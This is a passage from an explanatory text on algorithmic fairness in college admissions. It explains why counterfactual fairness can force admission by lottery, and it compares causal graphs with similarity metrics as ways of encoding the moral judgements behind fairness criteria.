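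Counterfactual fairness can force the college to hold a lottery. Suppose the college knows only race and test scores, and the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90 per cent chance. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance across the scores the applicant might have had in the other group. Since no one's chance exceeds 90 per cent, the chance at each of those scores must also be 90 per cent. If the applicant might have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 90 per cent chance, and by the same requirement so must all other applicants. Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, however well prepared they are. If the college has places for only 20 per cent of applicants, that chance must be 20 per cent.

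In the simulation, forbidding only the route through coaching also led to the lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test scores.

The lottery result does not apply to the earlier test-score example, because belonging to S lowers every applicant's score by exactly 10 points, so each person has only one possible score in the other group. The college can then admit S applicants with at least 50 points and T applicants with at least 60. The red car example is an exception for the same reason. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. If belonging to S lowered some people's scores by 2 points and others' by 18, the lottery result could apply. The approximate version of counterfactual fairness, which allows small differences for most people, might avoid it, though perhaps only by allowing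 a good deal of unfairness.

They suggest choosing policies by their expected results instead, using causal reasoning to predict how admission would affect each applicant. The best policies by this standard set a cut-off for each racial group, and the cut-offs may differ. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, an American college cannot lawfully use different cut-offs. Someone who believes that race should not affect admission through a certain pathway may also not think that extra graduates justify letting it do so. But the lottery is a problem for that person too, because it ignores the preparation that path-specific fairness was supposed to let the college consider.

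### The causal graph and the similarity metric

A similarity metric and a causal graph both require a moral judgement. A regulator using a metric decides how far apart two people are, while one using a graph decides which attributes to protect and which routes, proxies or resolving variables are acceptable, then estimates the effects from data.

The graph makes some disagreements easier to locate. Suppose one member of an admissions committee wants to add 4 points to S applicants' scores and another wants to add 10. They may disagree about how much of the gap comes from coaching, which is partly an empirical question. Or they may agree that coaching accounts for 4 points and preparation for 6, but disagree about whether a college should compensate for weaker preparation. A metric records only the number they settle on. But judging every route in a large graph takes a lot of work, which is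 one reason Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to label a few variables as proxies or resolving variables.

A causal criterion compares each person with a version of themselves in another group, so it can allow a sharp cut-off that admits an applicant from group S with 50 points and rejects another with 49. The Lipschitz condition compares different people, and it rules out this cut-off if the metric places the two applicants close together.

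The metric has another advantage if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right. A regulator can decide that an S applicant with 60 points deserves the same chance as a T applicant with 70 without saying what either would have scored as a member of the other group. But the regulator still needs a reason for choosing a 10-point difference rather than a 4-point one, and the most natural reasons are claims about how schooling and coaching affected the scores.
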